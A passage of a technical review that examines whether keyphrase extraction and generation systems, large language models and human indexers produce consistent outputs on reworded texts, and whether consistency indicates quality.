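| BART | 26.6 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 10.4 |
| BART-60p | 26.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
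| One2Set | 40.2 | 29.6 | 48.8 | 14.1 |

Consistency on the rewrites depends more on which generator is used than on whether a system is generative or extractive. The most consistent system is a generator, but the generators' Hooper scores span 28 points, while their average (44) is only 4 points below the extractors' average (48).

Hooper scores understate how much of each list recurs. If the lists are of equal length, TGRF's score of 57.6 could mean that up to about 73 percent of each list recurs, and TF-IDF's 49.3 means that between 2.5 and 3.3 of its five phrases recur on average.

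The extractors do less well on Rodgers' measure, which counts words instead of phrases. TF-IDF drops from second to fifth, MultipartiteRank drops from fifth to seventh, and the gap between the extractive and generative averages shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.5. CorrRNN, CopyRNN and TG-Net all overtake TF-IDF because more of the words stay the same when their lists change, as when "plane sweep" becomes "plane sweep algorithm". Hooper's measure is more suitable for someone who needs identical index entries. TF-IDF scores higher than these three systems on that measure, though it leads CorrRNN by only 0.3 points.

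### Do absent keyphrases make a generator less consistent?

TGRF produces the fewest absent keyphrases of any generator and is the most consistent, while One2Set produces nearly the most and is the least consistent. Houbre and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that generating absent keyphrases can reduce consistency.

Across all eight generators, the correlation between absent share and Hooper score, calculated from the table, is about −0.57. It weakens to about −0.17 without TGRF and strengthens to about −0.82 without One2Set-60p. Because removing a single system changes the correlation this much, it is poor evidence of a general rule.

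Comparing closely related generators removes some of the differences in design. The next table shows how many percentage points each score rose or fell when the researchers changed one thing about a generator.

| Change | Absent share | Hooper's, rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| CopyRNN to CorrRNN | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| TG-Net to TGRF | −16.3 | +11.9 |
| BART to BART-60p | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| One2Set to One2Set-60p | +0.9 | +18.6 |

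Only the change from TG-Net to TGRF clearly fits the conclusion. Houbre and colleagues also cite the BART pair, because the synthetic documents improve absent keyphrases and BART-60p scored slightly lower. But a difference of 0.6 points on 280 rewrites could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement in consistency came with almost no change in the absent share.

The absent share also measures how often a generator writes absent keyphrases, not how well it writes them. *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* (Mohan, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) collects published accuracy scores for the title-guided design with and without reinforcement learning. On Inspec, reinforcement learning raised the design's F1 score for absent keyphrases, which combines precision and recall, from 1.1 to 2.1 percent. So the training that made TGRF write fewer absent keyphrases seems to have made it slightly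 better at writing them. The training may also have made the model more consistent in another way, such as by making list lengths more stable.

Published consistency scores combine present and absent phrases, so they don't show which kind accounts for a generator's low score. Scoring the two separately would help. If a generator's present phrases recur after a rewrite and its absent ones don't, the absent ones are responsible for the low score.

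### The test on separate papers

For the second test, Houbre and colleagues looked for different papers on the same subjects. Inspec was too small, since even requiring only 20 percent overlap between the indexers' keyphrases produced just 16 pairs. They instead took pairs from the 20,000 test papers in KP20k, keeping those whose author-assigned keyphrases had a Hooper score of at least 50 percent, which gave 145 pairs from 225 papers.

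The results on this test fit the hypothesis much better. Every generator scored higher than both extractors, with One2Set-60p first at 16.5 and TF-IDF last at 6.3. One2Set, which ranked last on the rewrites, ranked second. The rank correlation between the two tests across the ten systems is about −0.48, again calculated from the table, so systems that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

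The second test doesn't measure consistency under rewriting, because the two papers in a pair report different work. The keyphrases their authors assigned can differ by up to half of the distinct phrases. For example, two hypothetical papers with the keyphrases "algorithms; design; train scheduling" and "algorithms; design; packet routing" would qualify as a pair because they share two of four distinct phrases. A system that returns "train scheduling" for the first and "packet routing" for the second has identified what each paper is about, but it scores zero.

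Houbre and colleagues argue that a homogeneous system should reach at least 50 percent on these pairs, as the papers' authors did. This threshold is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the authors' choices. For an index, assigning broad terms to many papers is useful only up to a point, because a search for "design" will return too many results.

Several features of the pairs favour generators. About 44 percent of the papers' keyphrases are mixed or unseen, meaning that at least one of their words is missing from the abstract, so no extractor can return them. The shared phrases are also unusually common and slightly shorter than average, at 1.7 words compared with 1.9. Training on KP20k exposes a generator to many examples of authors choosing such terms. The two systems with synthetic training data had a further advantage because, as Houbre and colleagues acknowledge, the method that produced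 those documents also relied on papers with shared keyphrases.

### Why the two kinds of system might differ

Houbre and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the generators' much larger vocabulary. If "prediction" and "generation" are almost equally probable as the next word, a small change in the input can reverse their ranking and change the keyphrase.

The vocabulary explanation can't account for the differences among the generators. One2Set and One2Set-60p have the same design and differ only in training data, yet their scores are 18.6 points apart. Houbre and colleagues suggest two ways the synthetic documents might have helped, but they tested neither. More varied documents might have improved the step in One2Set's training that matches each predicted phrase to a reference phrase before calculating the error. Alternatively, the additional documents might have strengthened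 the link between a context and its usual keyphrase. Restricting a generator to a fixed list of terms and measuring whether its consistency rises would test the vocabulary explanation directly.

Their other explanation concerns how explicit the link between two texts is. An original and its rewrite share most of their words, so an extractor can find the same phrases in both. Two papers on the same broad theme may share few of the words that express it, in which case only a generator can give both the same label. Accordingly, Houbre and colleagues write in the published abstract that generating absent keyphrases can reduce homogeneity "depending on the evaluation scenario", a qualification missing from the preprint's abstract. They suggest extracting phrases first and then using them to guide a generator.

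The extractors were more sensitive than the generators to how much a rewrite changed the wording, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Houbre and colleagues correlated each system's consistency on a rewrite with the share of the original's words that the rewrite kept (ROUGE-1). The correlation was 0.48 for TF-IDF and 0.40 for MultipartiteRank, compared with 0.09 to 0.37 for the generators. With rewrites that kept fewer of the original words, the extractors' consistency would probably fall more than the generators'.

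Houbre and colleagues also take the generators' weak correlations as a sign that rewording is not the only cause of their low scores. But a correlation can be weak even when rewording causes all of the inconsistency. If changing two words disrupts a generator's list as much as changing fifty, its score will not depend on the amount of rewording. Running the generators several times on the unchanged abstracts would separate the effect of rewording from random variation.

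### Was the comparison on rewrites fair?

Filtering out paraphrases that lose a keyphrase helps the extractors. For example, the filter would have rejected a paraphrase that replaced "plane sweep" with "sweep line". A generator could do better than an extractor on such paraphrases by returning the usual term for both versions when only one contains it.

The test therefore mostly omits the situation that motivated the hypothesis. To include it, someone who knows the field would have to approve the synonyms, accepting "sweep line" and rejecting "scanning method".

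Houbre and colleagues calculate that a perfectly consistent extractor could score at most 68.2 percent on these pairs, because rewriting breaks up some keyphrases, whereas a generator could reach 100 percent. That limit applies only to an extractor that returns exactly the indexers' phrases. If an abstract contains eight of them and the rewrite breaks up two, an extractor that returns all eight for the original and the remaining six for the rewrite scores 6/8 = 0.75. An extractor that returns the same five of the surviving six both times scores 1. TF-IDF and MultipartiteRank return five phrases of their own choosing, so they could score above 68.2 percent.

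The ceiling may be too low even for an extractor that returns the indexers' phrases. On average, 69.8 percent of the indexers' keyphrases are present in the back-translations and 65.6 percent in the paraphrases, or 68.2 percent when weighted by the number of rewrites. If the ceiling comes from this average, its denominator includes phrases that were already absent from the original, which a consistent extractor would leave out both times. Dividing by the 79 percent that were present in the originals gives a ceiling of about 87 percent.

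List length could favour either side, since the extractors always return five phrases while the generators decide how many to return.

Houbre and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they consider their collections too small for such a test. As a rough estimate, if a system's scores on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for short lists, its average over 280 pairs has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. On that assumption, TF-IDF, CorrRNN and One2Set-60p are indistinguishable, but TGRF's lead of 8 points and One2Set's deficit of almost 8 points against the next system are unlikely to be due to chance.

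### Large language models

The generators' designs date from 2017 to 2021, and none is a current large language model. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, but Houbre and colleagues did not score its keyphrases. Age matters less for models built specifically for this task, because their accuracy has risen slowly. Boudin and Aizawa found that a 2024 model was only 3.1 points more accurate on present keyphrases than the 2019 model that Houbre and colleagues call TGRF.

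Large language models behave differently. Mohan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3 Mini for keyphrases without examples. They sampled ten lists per abstract and ranked phrases by how many lists they appeared in. The table compares the resulting accuracy with published scores for the design behind TGRF.

| System | F1 for present keyphrases, Inspec | F1 for present keyphrases, KP20k |
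|---|---|---|
| Title-guided design with reinforcement learning | 30.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 49.9 | 28.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 54.7 | 19.7 |

The large models tend to return many keyphrases, most of them several words long. This suits Inspec, which has ten keyphrases per abstract, but not KP20k, which has about five. Mohan and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the effect on consistency is hard to predict. A rewrite has more opportunities to break up a long phrase, but a model that finds most of the indexers' phrases in the original may find many of them again in the rewrite. Combining ten lists should reduce random variation between runs, but it would not help if the new wording made a different phrase more probable in all ten.

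Khan, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Keywords Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service*, compared large models with extractors directly, though also on accuracy. They generated keywords from the descriptions of 38 datasets and used embeddings to compare them with keywords that experts had written. As a baseline, they scored each list against the experts' keywords for the other datasets, then rescaled the scores so that this baseline was 0 and a perfect match 1. With one of two embeddings, the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 scored 0.30 and the best extractor, YAKE, scored 0.19. Two smaller models scored 0.27 and 0.23, and were not significantly better than extraction. Before rescaling, Gemma 3 scored 0.75 and the baseline 0.63, so most of the raw score came from similarities that any two lists in the collection would have.

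Studies of other tasks measure how much large models' outputs change when the input is reworded. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the answers of 42 models to 30 open-ended prompts and their paraphrases. Average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the identical prompt and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and its paraphrases. Rewording therefore lowered average similarity by 0.04, but without a baseline from unrelated answers, it's unclear how large a drop that is.

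For questions with definite answers, Faghih and colleagues found inconsistency in 13 models across four datasets, even with random sampling turned off. Models often answered some phrasings of a question correctly and others incorrectly. Rates of inconsistency could differ about tenfold between models, so large language models are no more uniform than the older keyphrase generators.

The number of paraphrases per question also affects comparisons between such studies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of questions with a single consistent answer fell with each of five added paraphrases. Adding paraphrases cannot raise this share, so a model will tend to look less consistent in a study with five paraphrases per question than in a study with one.

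### Extracting facts and rules

An open information extraction system turns a sentence into short statements of fact, such as (Watson, has served as, Minority Leader). *Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 1,272 groups of sentences. The sentences in each group, about four on average, express the same facts with different syntax. A paraphrasing model produced the variants, then human annotators corrected them and listed the facts in each one.

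The comparison covers six systems that use linguistic rules or select words and spans from the sentence, along with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which composes its answers. A system's score for a group of sentences with the same meaning is its F1 on the sentence where it does worst. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how much of its original score each system lost.

| System | F1 on original sentences | F1 on the worst sentence in each group | Share lost |
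|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE6 | 55.2 | 35.8 | 35% |
| OpenIE4 | 53.9 | 33.9 | 37% |
| OpenIE5 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 51.6 | 27.5 | 47% |
| RnnOIE | 49.4 | 29.0 | 41% |
| ClausIE | 45.5 | 29.6 | 35% |
| SpanOIE | 36.0 | 22.6 | 37% |

ChatGPT lost the most, which fits the results on rewritten abstracts. SpanOIE lost the fewest points, and Qi and colleagues single it out as relatively robust for that reason, but it also started with the lowest score and lost a typical proportion of it.

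These losses overstate the effect of rewording, because the lowest of several scores is below their average even if wording makes no difference. If a system's F1 varied at random between 0.3 and 0.7 from sentence to sentence, it would average 0.5, but the lowest of four scores would average 0.38. A system loses more if its scores vary more for any reason, including random sampling. The comparison also includes only one generative model, which Qi and colleagues tested in spring 2023.

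The benchmark measures accuracy on each wording, not whether the outputs match. In one group of sentences, the correct facts include "has served as" for one sentence and "has been" for another, because each system is supposed to use the sentence's own words. A system that returned identical facts for both would lose credit on at least one.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a large language model. The system extracts access rules, such as which staff may view a patient's test results, from policy documents. The researchers paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three documents, discarded the 10 paraphrases that a second model flagged as changing the meaning, and compared accuracy on the originals and the remaining paraphrases. The figures below are for the version of the system that uses a single model.

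| Document | Exact match, original to paraphrase | Drop in percentage points | Drop when the action is ignored | Drop when scored by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 58.3% to 8.3% | 50.0 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
| Conference management | 89.5% to 47.4% | 42.1 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| Course registration | 58.3% to 22.2% | 36.1 | 25.0 | 13.9 |

Much of the first drop came from an instruction to copy the verb from the sentence. If a paraphrase changed "send" to "submit", the model correctly copied "submit" but was marked wrong because the reference still had "send". Scoring by meaning and reviewing every verdict by hand removed 56 to 61 percent of the drop.

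The instruction made a generative model work like an extractor, at least for verbs, so architecture alone doesn't determine how much a model's output depends on the input's wording. The same large model might be consistent to quite different degrees when asked to copy phrases from an abstract and when asked to choose standard terms for the abstract's topics.

The remaining drop of 14 to 19 points suggests that rewording also caused real errors, although the interval for course registration runs from a drop of 31 points to a gain of 3. The model's prompts contained examples in the original style, which favoured the original sentences. Adding several models that check and correct one another reduced the drop, when scored by meaning, to 8 points on the conference document, but with only 38 sentences the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 21 points to a gain of 5.

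Differences in style can also hide agreement between people and models. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compares human and machine answers to 44 questions about the documentation of simulation models. Similarity was low for 43 of the questions, which the paper attributes largely to writing style. Four large models agreed moderately to highly with one another. The texts stayed the same, so these results are more informative about scoring than about rewrites.

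### Summaries of paraphrased articles

A summary is longer than a keyphrase list, and its wording can vary more. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) reworded only the article sentences most relevant to the summary. For each sentence of a human-written summary, they found the most similar sentence in the article and replaced it with a paraphrase by Llama 2. They then compared summaries of the original and altered articles with the human-written ones.

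On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, four large language models lost 21 to 32 percent of their ROUGE-2 score, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. Two older generative models trained for summarisation, BART and Pegasus, lost 34 and 35 percent. On BERTScore, which compares embeddings, three of the four large models and both older models lost less than 1 percent.

The gap between the two measures suggests that much of the ROUGE loss comes from changes in wording. The paraphrased sentences were those worded most like the reference summary, so a model that follows the new wording will share fewer word pairs with the reference even if its summary contains the same facts. Paraphrasing randomly chosen other sentences lowered Llama 2's ROUGE-2 by only 4 percent, compared with 20. A smaller drop would be expected if the loss came from the reference's wording, but also if the models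 were not using those other sentences anyway.

The content seems to have changed too. Askari and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence and found that the models often drew on different parts of the articles once they were altered. Human raters preferred the human-written summary in four of eight combinations of model and dataset, the summary of the original article in three and the summary of the altered article in one, but eight comparisons are too few to show much.

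Random variation doesn't explain the average losses, since submitting the same article twice changed every score by less than 3.5 percent. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score rose by 16 percent on a set of BBC articles after the paraphrasing. The cause may be an OpenAI update to the model between September 2023, when it summarised the originals, and December, when it summarised the paraphrased articles. In a smaller run with random sampling turned off, its score fell by 3 percent.

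Askari and colleagues did not test an extractive summariser, which would copy whole sentences. Exact matching would especially understate the consistency of such a system, because a whole sentence rarely survives a rewrite intact, while a two-word keyphrase often does. A summariser that selected the same three sentences before and after the rewrite could still produce two summaries with no sentence in common. When a rewrite keeps the sentences in order, comparing the positions of the selected sentences would avoid this problem. Generated summaries have no such positions, so they need to be compared by content.

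## How much disagreement to expect from any system or person

TF-IDF's Hooper score of 49.3 percent on reworded abstracts is hard to judge without a baseline. It would look worse if trained indexers nearly always agreed, or if each abstract had only one correct list of keyphrases. It would look better if the system's lists varied just as much when the text stayed the same. TF-IDF's lists don't vary in that case, but a generator's might.

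### The same text submitted twice

When a language model samples, two runs on the same text can differ, and the temperature setting controls how much. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens (words or parts of words) more likely to be chosen, while a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that when language models suggested travel destinations, the top-five lists overlapped most at low temperatures and less at high ones.

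Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary between runs because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a trained model is a fixed function, so with perfectly precise arithmetic it would produce the same text every time. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

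The order of additions changes because servers process requests from several users together in a batch. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

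A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another, so the two answers differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. For two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning, it was about 2 points. Long outputs contain more near-ties between possible next tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less than the usual 16-bit kind, the variation in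 accuracy on these problems nearly disappeared.

A list of five keyphrases is usually shorter than 102 tokens, so rounding may seldom affect it, but short outputs can also differ between runs. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared repeated runs of tasks in which models call software tools, again at temperature zero. Only 100 of 180 pairs of runs had identical output, and 43 of the other 80 already differed at the first step.

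Researchers who run a model themselves can remove this noise by using slower serving software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes results independent of the batch and runs about 34 percent slower on average. Researchers who use a commercial service usually have to measure the noise by submitting each text more than once.

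### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on bird flu

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, measured how much answers vary when a question is repeated and when it is rephrased. They took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether a mother can pass the virus to a baby through breastfeeding. They asked each question 30 times in its original form and 30 times in each of five rephrasings, at a temperature of 1. They then compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated), rescaled so that unrelated answers would score about 0.5.

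GPT-5 scored 0.932 on repeats and 0.962 on rephrasings, so it seemed more consistent when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.968 and 0.966. The GPT-5 result comes at least partly from the method. The researchers compared single answers for repeats, but for rephrasings they compared averages of the 30 answers to each version, and averaging removes most of the random variation. Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that this may raise the rephrasing score.

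The size of the effect can be estimated. Let s be the average cosine similarity between two answers to the same question. The average of 30 such answers has a squared length of (1 + 29s)/30, so two averages of 30 answers to the identical question would have a similarity of about:

s / [(1 + 29s)/30].

For GPT-5, 0.932 on the rescaled measure corresponds to s = 0.864, and the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling. The reverse calculation estimates the similarity between single answers to different rephrasings by multiplying the similarity between the averages by their squared length. The last two columns of the table are estimated this way, assuming that answers vary as much under each rephrasing as under the original question.

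| Model | Repeats, single answers | Rephrasings, averages | Repeats, averages (estimated) | Rephrasings, single answers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

When compared on the same basis, both models were probably a little less consistent across rephrasings than across repeats. The single-answer estimates are also closer to the experience of a user, who sees one answer rather than the average of 30.

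Each rephrasing also asked for a particular style of reasoning, such as starting from a prior belief and updating it with evidence, and GPT-5's answers to the rephrasings were over 60 percent longer on average. Some of the small remaining gap may therefore come from answering a different request.

### Separating rewording from noise

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, divide the variance in scores across equivalent versions of a text by the variance across exact repeats. They had three language models score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, using temperature zero throughout. The models scored each unchanged plan five times, and also scored 55 variants of it that changed the order, format or wording but not the itinerary.

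If each variant gets one score, the variance across variants includes both repeat noise and the effect of rewording. When the ratio of this variance to the variance from repeat noise is 1, rewording adds no variance. The share due to rewording is 1 − 1/ratio. The table lists this share with some results for groups of eight.

| Model and plan quality | Variance across variants | Variance across repeats | Ratio | Share due to rewording |
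|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, medium | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, high | 1.22 | 0.49 | 2.49 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, medium | 0.46 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 47% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, medium | 1.67 | 0 | Infinite | 100% |

Nearly all of DeepSeek's variation on medium-quality plans also occurs when the plan is unchanged, while all of Gemini's comes from the rewording. Without the repeats on unchanged plans, the two models would look similarly sensitive to wording.

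The ratio was 2.64 for medium- and high-quality plans together. Zheng and colleagues say that rewording caused 2.6 times as much variation as the models' own randomness. But the 2.64 includes that randomness, so rewording alone added about 1.6 times as much.

The individual ratios are rough because there were only about five plans for each combination of group size and quality. DeepSeek's ratio was 0.82 for medium-quality plans and groups of five, which is probably an estimation error, since rewording is unlikely to make a model less variable. The ratio also becomes infinite for any system with no repeat noise, however small the effect of rewording, so reports should include both variances alongside it.

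For keyphrase lists, the number of phrases that appear in only one of two lists can replace the variance. Suppose a generator that samples returns five phrases for each of four abstracts:

| Abstract | Phrases shared by original and rewrite | Phrases shared by two runs on the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| Average Hooper score | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The generator scores 0.34 on the rewrites, but only 0.38 when the same text is run again unchanged. Across the four abstracts, 20 phrases appear in only one list after rewriting, compared with 18 after an unchanged rerun. The ratio is 20/18 = 1.11, so about 90 percent of the mismatches after rewriting are run-to-run noise. Lowering the temperature would probably help this generator more than training it on paraphrases.

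Houbre and colleagues report no repeat runs for their eight generators, so an unknown part of each generator's inconsistency on the rewrites could be noise.

### People indexing the same article

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. In a 1983 study, *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, Funk and Reid found 760 articles that human indexers had indexed twice and compared the two sets of terms. Both sets came from the same controlled vocabulary, which had about 27,000 headings by 2015.

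*12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) compares these results with those of the library's Medical Text Indexer, a program that suggests terms from an article's title and abstract. All figures use Hooper's measure. Check tags are routine labels that indexers must consider for every article, such as species, sex and age group.

| Type of term | Two human indexings, 760 articles | Program and human, 673,125 articles |
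|---|---|---|
| Check tags | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| Geographic terms | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Main headings | 48.2% | 35.2% |

Agreement was far from complete even on check tags, which leave little room for judgement. For main headings, 48.2 percent means that between about half and two thirds of the headings on one list also appeared on the other, if the lists were equally long. Funk and Reid found more agreement on an article's central concepts than on its peripheral points.

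Mork and colleagues conclude that the program agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For main headings, this is true only in a set of journals selected because the program performs well on them, where agreement is 48.9 percent. In those journals, the human indexer starts from the program's list and corrects it, which would raise agreement even if the program were no better.

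Iivonen cites one review of 25 studies in which average consistency ran from 4 to 82 percent, and another, by Leonard, in which the range was 12.6 to 65 percent. Most averages were around 30 to 40 percent. The studies used different formulas, which partly explains the extremes. In a Finnish study, ten people indexed ten books with 167 different terms, only three of which everyone used.

Organisations that share a vocabulary can still disagree. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, compared two organisations that used the same thesaurus and found 24 percent agreement in one sample and 45 percent in another. The organisations disagreed partly because they had different policies, chose different concepts and indexed different amounts of detail.

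### Terms, concepts and the same indexer later

Some of this disagreement is about what to call a topic rather than which topic a document covers. Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, found low consistency among indexers from different organisations, but the figures clearly depended on whether consistency was measured by terms, concepts or broader aspects of a subject.

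Four indexers described the book on labour disputes with an average consistency of 15.6 percent. One used "strikes", another "labour disputes" and a third "industrial action". If these terms count as one concept, and "wood-processing industry" and "paper industry" count as another, consistency rises to 45 percent. This count is generous, since a strike is only one kind of labour dispute. Someone searching the index for "strikes" would still miss the book if it were indexed only under "labour disputes".

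Having one person index the same document twice, as Hurwitz did, is closer to comparing a system with itself. Iivonen left a month between the two sessions because an indexer who repeats the task on the same day may remember the first set of terms. Iivonen's indexers agreed with themselves clearly more than with each other, on both terms and concepts.

### Why human and model scores are not directly comparable

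The 48.2 percent for MEDLINE headings and TF-IDF's 49.3 percent on rewrites come from tests that differ in several ways, some favouring the system and others the professional. The similar scores therefore don't show that the system is as consistent as a professional.

| | MEDLINE | Rewritten abstracts | Which score this probably raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two indexings, presumably by different people | One system with itself | The system's |
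| Text | The same article both times | An original and a rewrite | The people's |
| Possible terms | A controlled vocabulary without competing synonyms | Any phrase in the text, or any the generator can write | The people's |
| Material | The full article | Title and abstract | The system's, since there are fewer details to choose from |

We can't reliably add up these effects. A fair comparison would give the same indexers an abstract and, some months later, its rewrite, and let them choose phrases as freely as the system does. Both the indexers and the system would also need to index the unchanged abstract a second time.

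The human figures show that perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard for choosing subject terms. If trained indexers with the same article and vocabulary agree on only about half of the distinct headings, a similar score for a system doesn't necessarily mean it chose terms that no competent indexer would choose. The figures don't show whether more consistent indexing is also better indexing.

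### Tasks with several right outputs

Some disagreement involves no error on either side. Suppose an abstract has ten equally good keyphrases, about as many as the Inspec indexers assigned, and a system picks five of them at random each time. Every phrase it returns is correct, but its average Hooper score is 0.35. A system that always picked the same five would be no more accurate, but it would score 1. If there were eight good phrases instead of ten, the random system would average 0.47, and with six it would average 0.72.

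Real systems also return bad phrases, so this example doesn't explain their scores. It shows how low a faultless system could score and that the expected score depends on how many right answers a document has. Long articles on several topics will tend to produce less consistent lists than short ones on a single topic, even if the system handles both equally well.

Variation is a fault if the outputs can't both be right, or if someone needs them to be the same.

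| Task | Can different outputs both be right? | Does someone need the same output? | Is variation a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the network that first aired *Seinfeld* | No | Yes | Yes, at least one answer is wrong |
| Suggesting places for a holiday | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Giving readers a rough idea of a paper | Yes | Seldom | Usually not |
| Assigning index entries | Yes | Yes, people who look under a particular entry | Yes |
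| Listing all the serious side effects of a drug | No, if each list has to be complete | Yes | Yes, at least one list is incomplete or wrong |
| Scoring a travel plan to train another model | Only within a narrow range | Yes, the training compares scores | Yes |

Zheng and colleagues studied the last case. In the training method they discuss, a model writes several plans for the same request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If a plan's score changes with its wording, the training may reward a worse plan because of how it presents the itinerary.

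Repeat noise causes the same harm, because a plan can also get an undeserved score when nothing about it has changed. Scoring the same plan repeatedly identifies the cause of the inconsistency, but the inconsistency still matters to anyone who needs a stable output.

Changing the task can sometimes reduce the number of correct outputs. For example, an indexing service could ask for every main topic instead of five. If an abstract has ten good phrases, a system that finds exactly those ten would return the same list for the abstract and its rewrite, and score 1.

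## Whether inconsistent outputs are worse outputs

When a system gives different outputs for two versions of the same text, it is natural to suspect that it is often wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. The original and the rewrite mean the same.
2. The two outputs differ in substance, not only in wording.
3. They differ more than two runs on an unchanged text would.
4. The task has one right output.
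5. Therefore, the system is often wrong.

Drift in meaning, strict matching rules and repeat noise can make premises 1 to 3 false. Even if all three hold, whether the conclusion follows depends on premise 4. If a question has only one right answer and a system gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. This is true even if random sampling caused the difference, so premise 3 affects only whether the difference can be attributed to the change in wording. If a task has several right outputs, two different outputs can both be right.

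### Two opposed systems

Suppose ten keyphrases suit an abstract equally well. System A returns the same five useless terms for every text. System B returns five of the ten for the original abstract and the other five for its rewrite. In the table, precision is the share of returned phrases that are right, and recall is the share of right phrases that the system returns.

| | Consistency | Precision | Recall |
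|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who chose between them by consistency would pick A. B's lists are incomplete, but they contain no errors.

Real models can behave like System A, especially early in training. Srikanth and colleagues trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to judge whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, using between 1 and 100 percent of the available examples. With 5 percent or less, the models gave the same answer to every problem, so they were highly consistent but only about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing. With more examples, they learned to tell problems apart, and their accuracy rose while their consistency fell.

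A model can also be consistent because it declines to answer. Faghih and colleagues asked two similar models hard factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and labelled each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The last column shows how often the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Label differed |
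|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 3.2% | 95.9% | 2.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 3.5% | 39.0% | 57.5% | 15.7% |

LLaMA-3 8B was less consistent but gave almost four times as many right answers. It also gave twelve times as many wrong ones, so whether its outputs are better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Consistency and quality in indexing

Library researchers had the same debate about human indexers. *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* (Cooper, 1969) examines the common assumption that agreement between indexers indicates good indexing. It states two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected, then refutes both with a single counterexample. Cooper concludes that consistency measurements will be of little use as clues to quality until someone derives equations relating the two.

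A counterexample refutes a general rule, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice. *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* suggests that the rule could fail, for example, if indexers have all learned the same bad principles.

*Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency* (Rolling, 1981) separates consistency from quality and effectiveness. Indexing has high quality if its terms accurately represent the document's content, and it is effective if searches retrieve the document whenever it is relevant. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) reports that Rolling showed the three do not necessarily change in proportion. Rolling still suggested using consistency to assess indexing in working systems that have no reference set.

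An indexing policy can raise consistency while making the index less useful. Golub and colleagues report that indexers tend to choose the same first term for a document's main subject but agree less as they add more terms. Agreement also falls when the terms are more specific or the vocabulary is larger. A library could therefore become more consistent by giving every computer science paper only the term "algorithms", but a reader looking for plane sweep methods would no longer find them.

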